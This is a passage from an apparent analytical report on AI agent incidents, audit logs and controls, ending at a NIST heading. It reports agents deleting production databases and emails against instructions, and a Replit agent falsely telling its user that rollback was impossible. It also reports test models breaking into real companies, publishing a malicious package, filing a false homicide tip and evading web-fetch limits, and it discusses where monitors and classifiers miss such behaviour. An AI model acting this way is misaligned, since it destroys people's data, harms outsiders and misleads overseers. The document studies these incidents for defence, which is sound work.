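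Crane would have noticed in time to use such a delay, since he says he alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. But the delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes. An agent that connected to the database and emptied every table would not trigger it, because the volume would still be there.

### Replit: a freeze in the form of an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code in response to chat messages. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

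The freeze existed only as an instruction. SaaStr reports that the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results. The app used one database for both development and real customers, which Lemkin's team hadn't known, so any experiment by the agent ran on live data whether or not there was a freeze.

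The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may not have had the relevant facts. If Lemkin had relied on its answer, he might have lost the data permanently.

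Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that month that the separation was in beta. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach production when a user publishes the app, after Replit flags those that could remove data and the user approves them.

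This is a much stronger control than a freeze written in a chat, because a disobedient agent can damage only the development copy. A few gaps remain:

- A user can still approve a harmful change when publishing, so the last step depends on someone reading the warning.
- Separation reached some apps slowly. Under Replit's older system, a copied app could share a database with the original, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in June 2026.
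- The restriction concerns the production database that Replit manages. An app that keeps its live data with another provider needs its own limits there.

Recovery has also changed. The agent's checkpoints now restore the development database but not production. Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, for seven days by default, and users can restore it to any second in that period or turn the history off. A restore replaces all the live data, so legitimate changes made since the chosen moment are lost, but users can first inspect the earlier records without altering anything.

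SaaStr argues that the planning mode still doesn't enforce a true code freeze. It stops changes only while it is on. The separation makes this limitation less important for the database, though.

### Explanations that agents generate afterwards

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion. Its reply included "I violated every principle I was given", and several news outlets called the reply a confession. Replit's agent similarly told Lemkin that it had panicked.

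These replies are weak evidence about why the agents ran the destructive commands. As Live Science points out, a model generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. When a user asks an agent why it destroyed a database, the prompt contains the accusation, the command and the rules, so an apology citing those rules is a likely continuation. The model could produce much the same text whatever had led to the command.

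Some of the agents' statements can still be useful, because investigators can check them against the session. The PocketOS agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. The user's messages and the agent's tool calls would confirm or refute both claims. Nothing in the session could confirm that an agent had "guessed" or "panicked" in the way a person does. Replit's agent made a false statement about rollback, which Lemkin could check.

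It isn't clear that the PocketOS agent broke the rule it admitted breaking. The rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which change a project's version history, but the agent sent a request to Railway's API, which isn't a git command. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. A sensible reader would extend the quoted rule to databases, but a program that enforced it literally would have allowed the deletion.

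Alger quotes a security executive who says the agent "intentionally disregarded" its instructions. The accounts support only the claim that the instructions were in the prompt and the agent deleted the data anyway.

### OpenClaw: an inbox and a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent she was running on a Mac mini. Fortune (2026) confirms her role and quotes her post about the agent deleting her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, but started deleting emails when she used it on her real one.

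Yue could see the deletions from her phone but couldn't stop them from there. In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she had to run to the computer.

Yue suggested that the real inbox was too large for the model to take in at once. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox triggered compaction, which summarises older messages and can lose early instructions. That would explain why the agent worked well for weeks on a small inbox but failed on the real one. But Yue wasn't certain. She thought she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she tried to remove them all earlier.

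The size of the loss is also uncertain. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as "hundreds" in another AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* more cautiously lists the event as an attempt to delete emails. Some mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so the loss may not have been permanent. The case is good evidence that an instruction to wait can fail, but much weaker evidence of serious harm.

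### Records and controls in the three cases

In each case a record showed what the agent was doing or had done. The table compares when someone could have used it.

| Case | Record | When a person could have read it | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion command in the agent's session | As the command ran, at the earliest | Look for surviving backups |
| Replit | The chat and the agent's commands | After the deletion, in practice | Roll the database back |
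| OpenClaw | Messages on Yue's phone | While the deletions continued | Stop the rest, but only at the computer |

Better logging would have changed little at PocketOS. Even if Crane had read the command as it ran and halted the agent a second later, Railway would already have received the request. Yue's agent, by contrast, deleted emails one after another, so a working stop button on her phone would have saved some of them.

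The next table matches the controls with the incidents. The verdicts are inferred from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the events with the controls in place.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential | Stops it, if the token can't delete volumes | Stops it, if the agent can't write to live data | Stops it, if the agent can only read mail |
| Confirmation by the service | Stops it, if a person has to confirm and refuses | Same | Same |
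| Tool-call gate | Stops it, if requests to Railway need approval and a person refuses | Stops it, if the gate denies writes during the freeze | Stops it, if deletions need approval and Yue refuses |
| Separate backups | Doesn't stop it, but limits the loss | Same | Same |
| Input screening | No effect | No effect | Probably no effect |
| Instruction in the prompt | Present, and failed | Present, and failed | Present, and failed |

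Input screening would have blocked nothing at PocketOS or Replit, because by all accounts neither agent had read anything hostile. The same is probably true of OpenClaw, although an inbox contains messages from strangers and Yue never settled on a cause.

A request for confirmation has to reach a person by a route the agent doesn't control. Crane suggested that Railway require the user to type the volume's name, or send a request for approval by text message or email. An agent that can find a volume's ID can probably find and type its name too. Email approval is better, but it would fail with an agent that can access the mailbox, as Yue's could.

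At PocketOS, a runtime check could have recognised the agent's shell command fairly easily because its text contained the word `volumeDelete`. Many shell commands are harder to classify. A permission prompt would have shown the command to a person, who might still have approved it out of habit. According to Chandler, Crane complained that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against destructive actions. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

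### What a handful of public cases can support

Most of these accounts come from people who lost data or from companies that had to answer for the loss. Crane was in dispute with two suppliers and had contacted a lawyer, while Railway had customers to reassure. Because their interests were opposed, their accounts are most trustworthy where they agree. Both describe the same request, a token with too many permissions, and an API that deleted the volume immediately. The verdicts on PocketOS in the table depend mainly on those points. Crane's account is the main evidence for what the agent did beforehand.

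The publicity these cases received is also unrelated to how typical they are. Lemkin and Crane wrote posts that many people read, and Fortune says Yue's post made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. An agent that wipes an unknown developer's database may never make the news, and a gate that blocks a deletion almost certainly won't. A collection of incidents therefore can't measure how often agents destroy data or how often controls prevent it.

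Larger counts have the same problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank cited by Chandler, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Many such actions destroy nothing, and the figure comes without the number of uneventful runs. The rate would be about one in 1,400 if there had been a million runs, but about one in 1.4 million if there had been a billion.

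Reports of destroyed data have continued since PocketOS. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. These reports show that the problem persists, but not whether it is becoming more common relative to how much work agents do.

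### Permissions, backups and the model

Several security specialists blame the PocketOS loss on the agent's access rather than on the model. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Alger that the agent "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unlimited permissions. Others in the same article call it a failure of governance or access control. Most of them work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in this diagnosis.

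The argument is still strong. Railway's API handled the request as it would have handled one from an ordinary script, and a careless employee or a faulty program with the same token could have done the same damage. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the deletion in each case. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, which would have shortened the disruption whatever caused the deletion.

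Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, drew a similar conclusion from a deletion in March 2026. According to Chandler, Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. While trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, the agent deleted the site's production database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. To prevent another loss, he added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and settings that protect the database from deletion. None of these measures changed the agent, although he admitted relying on it too much.

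The model's behaviour also contributed to the data loss at PocketOS. After a credential mismatch, the agent searched unrelated files for a stronger credential, the kind of overeager behaviour that Anthropic's threat model describes. An ordinary script would have used only the credentials its programmer gave it. The token the agent found had presumably sat in its file harmlessly until an agent could find it and work out how to use it. A model that stopped to ask about the mismatch would not have deleted the database.

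Blaming permissions is therefore an incomplete explanation, but it is the better guide to what a company should fix first. A company can check what each of its tokens permits, test whether last night's backup restores, and search its files for forgotten credentials before giving an agent access to those files. It can't easily establish how often a model will propose a disastrous command, and Crane's company had already been using what he considered the best model on sale.

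## Searching stored transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed

Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within minutes because the data belonged to his own company. When an agent damages a stranger's system, the record of the run may be the operator's only sign of the damage. Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 are close to a natural test of how useful such records are. The company had kept transcripts of its models' test runs, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls with their results, which is far more than most audit logs contain. Some of the runs had harmed outsiders, and Anthropic found out weeks or months later.

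### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The first cases came from capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The targets were supposed to be fictional. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the internet open. Three models attacked real organisations:

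- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
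- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach before publishing had detected any of this. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three incidents, in six of 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July.

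The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. Finding it took only about a day, and nearly all of the delay was because nobody had looked. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the three-month gap and pointed out that the review had started only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers had picked 1 percent of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs would have been 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 percent. A 10 percent sample would have had about a 53 percent chance of missing all six.

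### The batch that the first search missed

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Because there were many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic reported in September that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January.

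Anthropic attributes the gap to the search method, but the scope may have contributed too. The incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments were sealed, so a search limited to runs they thought might be open could repeat that error. An agentic search also gives little indication of what it has skipped. If staff had started from a complete list of stored runs and marked off each one as it was searched, they would have seen that some had not been.

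In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target machine a conflicting network address, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was also misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The transcript recorded its attempts to stop, but nobody was reading it. An alert on the first failed abort could have led someone to end the run before the break-in.

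After this discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its team for testing dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of agents working under other agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent.
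2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The first stage applied the same test to every transcript, so it didn't depend on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. The second stage needed a model because a person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. If a search missed 40 percent of such incidents and its misses were independent, it would still have a 13 percent chance of finding all four.

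Anthropic had already found all four incidents in smaller sets of transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that it needed the large search to discover them. The article makes a stronger point that few developers have the resources to have a model review millions of transcripts. However, few companies have that many to review.

### How much time there was to stop the runs

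The affected runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A person or program reading the transcripts as they grew could have halted the runs partway, but the amount of warning would have varied greatly.

Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th. An alarm for unexpected internet access would have given staff many hours to act before any outside system installed the package.

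In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent its first 1,800 actions on the intended target. It found the real company at action 1,816, began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841 and deleted a user's account at about action 1,911. At the average pace of these runs, the download began 7 to 25 minutes after the model found the company. An engineer who checked the transcript every few hours would probably have been too late. A check that blocked the first connection to an outside system would have prevented both the download and the deletion.

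PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour, before Anthropic knew about it. Fifteen systems had already installed it, but the removal protected anyone who might have installed it later. In terms of the timing model, PyPI's short response time limited harm that was still growing. Anthropic's transcripts were far more detailed, but they could not help limit that harm before anyone read them.

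### The false police tip

In another case, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real, unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic had assigned it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

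The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), officials didn't explain why it went to spam, so this may have been luck.

The police say Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the same date and says the company found the tip in its own test logs. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police and Anthropic may have met on 8 October, which would explain the difference. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

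Anthropic published the result of its 481-million-transcript search on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the tip. The search ruled out only cases as severe as the four break-ins, and Anthropic considers the tip much less severe, so the two findings don't conflict. But they show that what a search finds depends heavily on what its designers define as an incident. A reviewer looking for cyberattacks may not notice a polite message on a public form.

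The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Whether the model disobeyed is debatable. Only the ban on destructive submissions might cover a false tip, which can waste investigators' time but doesn't destroy anything in the usual sense. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned can happen with lists of prohibitions, nobody noticed the omission until the model had acted.

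### What a rule on form submissions would have done

Suppose Anthropic had run the test behind a gate with this rule:

```
DENY  web_request(method, address)
      if method is not GET
      and address is outside the test environment
```

Browsers normally use the GET method to request a page and usually use POST to send a completed form. The rule belongs in a proxy between the browser and the internet, because a browser agent's tool call may specify only a click at a certain point on the screen. The proxy must also be able to read encrypted web traffic. Assuming the police form used POST, the run would have gone as follows.

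| What the model does | Request that reaches the proxy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the page about the homicide | GET | Allow |
| Types the invented sighting into the form | None | Nothing to check |
| Submits the form | POST | Deny |

The gate can deny the request without determining whether the sighting is true or whether a false tip counts as destructive. It denies the request instead of holding it for approval because nobody supervises an automated run closely enough to answer. If each denial also sent an alert, staff could have learned about the attempted tip that night.

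The rule would also block many harmless tasks, such as searching a site whose search box sends POST requests. Testers could avoid this by approving particular sites or giving the model offline copies of pages. Some forms use GET and put the text in the web address, so the rule would miss them.

A rule about forms might also miss other behaviour that Anthropic disclosed on the same day. Some models used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages. Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Both could involve only GET requests. A list of approved sites would cover more of these cases.

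*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company has also built tooling that, in its own tests, blocked every case from its October report.

### Replaying the incidents through blocking checks

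The stored transcripts also let Anthropic test which checks would have stopped the break-ins. In August, it had built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviours in these incidents.

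The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against use in cyberattacks would have blocked all three of the incidents found in July. But they flagged each transcript within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), during the instructions for the exercise, so they would have stopped the legitimate test too. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. These results suggest that a customer would find it hard to carry out such an attack with Fable 5, but they don't show that the classifiers can distinguish a real target from a practice one.

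Auto mode, which reviews a coding agent's proposed actions before they run, would have blocked two of the three runs. It would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

Anthropic tested an after-the-fact monitor on the same transcripts, and it missed one of the three incidents. The monitor could have led Anthropic to discover the other two incidents weeks or months earlier, but it could not have prevented the break-ins.

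Anthropic ran these tests on the incidents that had led it to build the new live monitors, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors will handle a new kind of failure. A test on harmful transcripts also can't measure how often a monitor would stop harmless runs.

Replaying a transcript is also limited because a block changes what the agent does next, as Ray's work on gates points out. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting models continue from the point where auto mode would have blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, but Anthropic ran too few tests to establish how often the model would eventually succeed.

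### What the transcripts made possible

The transcripts didn't prevent any of the break-ins, but without these records the affected organisations might never have learned what happened. By September, Anthropic had notified all the organisations, so they could at least replace any leaked credentials.

The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its explanation. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said that Claude had generally mistaken the real systems for parts of a simulation, a conclusion it based largely on the models' written reasoning. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task and their behaviour as reckless.

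In experiments on the stored runs, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the original run, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

The July report had also praised the internal research model for stopping once it realised that its target was real. When researchers restarted the run from around that point, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

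These experiments are better evidence than the explanations Crane and Lemkin got from their agents, because the researchers could change one part of a run and measure what the model did next. In one test, they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run of 1,881 actions may therefore have little influence by the end, although the test covered only reminders a few turns old.

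Outside reviewers can use the transcripts too. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine them, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript. Preparing for the review led staff to the missed batch before METR had reported anything.

The incidents led to new controls that act before harm occurs. Besides building the blocking classifier, Anthropic asked its testing partners to monitor runs in real time and end any that go outside their permitted scope. It also asked them to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. Partners should also verify before every evaluation that the test environment has no unintended internet access. Anthropic's July report lists carefully checking internet access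 among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and staff could have done this before the first run produced a transcript.

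## What audit logs leave out, and what laws ask of them

Anthropic could reconstruct its models' break-ins because it had kept full transcripts. An ordinary audit log holds much less, and it may be all an investigator has after an incident. Whether the shop can work out what its agent did to account 311 depends on what someone decided to record months earlier.

### What one entry should hold

Along with prompts and responses, Microsoft advises developers to log the origin of each retrieved text, the arguments of each tool call and the permissions in effect. The ISACA contributor would add the policies that the system evaluated, and whether the controls that should have applied actually ran. For the deletion in step 4, the shop's entry might look like this:

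```
call:        88213-4
time:        2026-12-04 14:02:11 UTC
agent:       support-agent, version 12
on behalf of: employee 204
credential:  ticket-4812-db (this customer's records only)
input:       ticket 4812; account query in step 3 (2 rows)
request:     delete_accounts(account = 907)
verdict:     allow; policy version 3; 1 account matched
effect:      1 row deleted (database log, entry 99310)
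```

Each part helps a reviewer with a different problem.

| Part of the entry | What a reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Agent and employee | Distinguish the agent's deletion from one the employee made |
| Credential | Know which access to revoke |
| Input | Distinguish the model's own mistake from a hostile ticket |
| Exact request | Know which account the agent meant to delete |
| Verdict | Distinguish a bad rule from a check that never ran |
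| Effect | Know whether the deletion happened, and how much it removed |

The harness should record everything up to and including the verdict before it runs the call, then add the effect as a second entry with the same call number. If a request has no matching effect, the agent may have crashed partway through, and staff should check the database before anyone retries.

Microsoft also recommends an identifier that stays the same throughout a conversation, since some attacks take many turns that each look harmless. The shop needs to search by account as well, because an attacker can spread an attack over several tickets.

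### Events that never reach the log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, is supposed to leave an audit record when it summarises a file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes didn't. Korman explains in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could prevent the record just by asking Copilot not to link to the file it summarised. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving an audit record. It could also happen by accident, and Korman found the problem while trying to produce log entries to test a product.

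Descriptions of the gap differ slightly. Korman calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes information missing from the audit event. All three can be correct if Copilot recorded that a conversation took place but left out the file. An investigator searching for everyone who had opened that file would still have missed the conversation.

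Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. According to Korman, the company said on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. Customers who checked their logs during that time could have been falsely reassured, with no warning to doubt the results.

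Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a related gap in Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. The log had no record that they had changed the agent's authentication, changed its conversation logging, shared it or published it. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users, switched off the record of their conversations, published the new version and extracted the agent's data without creating the expected log entries.

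Microsoft fixed the four events by October 2025, and they passed Datadog's retest. In November, the two events for authentication and conversation logging failed again. Datadog still found them unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, so it benefits from such findings, but any customer can repeat the test. The shop could perform each important action on a test account, check that the right entry appears, and do this again after updates.

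### Who acted, and who wrote the record

If the support agent logs in to the database with the employee's password, the database records the deletion as the employee's. Copilot normally avoids this by recording a Copilot interaction on the user's behalf instead of a file access by the user, an approach Korman considers correct.

At PocketOS, a log that identified callers only by their tokens would have pointed to the token's original purpose, managing web domains, and would not have shown that an agent was involved.

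The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical attack on a purchasing agent. The attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The resulting logs "appear legitimate" because a trusted agent did carry out those actions. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, which would prevent confusion between agents. But to find this attacker, a reviewer would also need to know which input led to each payment.

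A record that the agent writes about itself is even weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. The shop's agent might report "I removed the duplicate account" even if it had deleted both accounts, so the effect in the sample entry comes from the database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

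### Logs that an agent can alter

In another of the agencies' invented cases, an agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the deletion succeeds because the agent's own permissions allow it.

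The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. Keeping a trustworthy record therefore requires a blocking check too.

An append-only store accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. Hash chaining lets an auditor verify that nobody has got around this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The log computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

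hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an old entry therefore changes every hash from that point on. In a toy example, each entry is a number, and the starting hash is 0. Each new hash is the previous one multiplied by 10, plus the entry, reduced to the remainder after division by 97. The entries 12, 45 and 30 then give the hashes 12, 68 and 31. If someone changes the second entry to 46, the hashes become 12, 69 and 41. An auditor who wrote down 31 the night before can tell that the log has changed. With numbers this small, a forger could easily find other entries that give the same final hash, but SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for such a search to be practical.

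The auditor needs the saved hash because someone who controls the log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, making the forged chain look consistent. The shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a place where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change it.

| What happens to the record of step 4 | Does the saved hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the account number | Yes |
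| Someone deletes the entry | Yes |
| Someone changes the entry and recomputes the later hashes | Yes |
| Someone changes the entry before the shop saves a hash that covers it | No |
| The harness never writes the entry | No |
| The harness records account 907 when the agent deleted account 311 | No |

A valid chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the shop saved the hash, but not that the entries were complete or true. Putting Microsoft's Copilot records into a hash chain, for example, would not have supplied the missing file names.

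To find missing or false entries, the shop needs a second source. It could compare the harness's log each night with the database's own list of deletions. A deletion that appears only in the database's list would suggest that the agent, or someone else, had used a path that the harness doesn't record.

### Private data in the log

The input field in the sample entry only points to ticket 4812. If the shop logged the full text, as a thorough investigation might require, it would copy the customer's message into a second system that other people can read. Passwords and other secrets can end up there too. Anthropic's transcripts, for example, would have held the credentials and personal information that its model read in the January break-in.

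Microsoft leaves each organisation to balance the needs of investigators against privacy and legal limits on retention, and recommends encryption and access controls for the retained data. Append-only storage makes this balance harder because it does not allow erasure, and a customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased.

One solution is to keep the sensitive text in a separate store and put only a reference and a hash of the text in the log. The shop can later delete the text without breaking the chain. But a plain hash can reveal a short text such as an email address, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the shop stores that value with the text and deletes both together.

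Log volume is another reason to be selective. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which reviewers struggle to find what matters.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains separate duties to keep logs and to let people intervene. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and hiring. An online shop's support agent would probably be outside both groups. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it.

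*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, the article lists no specific fields, so the provider has to decide whether to include tool arguments or policy verdicts. It also doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

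The European Commission's *Article 14* covers intervention. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must also be able to override or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The table shows how the Act divides these duties.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Recording |
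| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Recording |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Recording |
| Article 14 | Provider | Make it possible for people to override and stop the system | Intervention |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign competent people with authority to oversee it | Intervention |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk | Both |
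| Article 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Security |

The retention rules come from *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and from the European Commission's *Article 26*. They set a six-month minimum, which data-protection law can change. Six months is short for incidents that nobody notices at first. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, when a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would already have deleted the evidence.

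The rules for biometric identification show this division most clearly. Article 14 prohibits a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 12 requires the system to log who those people were. A company that logged two names but acted before those people had confirmed the match would still violate Article 14.

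For other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an action to wait for approval. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for a stop button to help. If an agent can do serious harm that quickly, effective oversight seems to require a check before the action, but the article lets providers choose measures that suit the risk.

Article 15 is about resisting errors and attacks. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions measures to prevent data poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. A log can help a company investigate such an attack, but keeping one wouldn't meet a duty to prevent it.

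None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It left the text of all five articles unchanged but added an easier way to comply with Article 15, because a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

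The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### NIST's security controls

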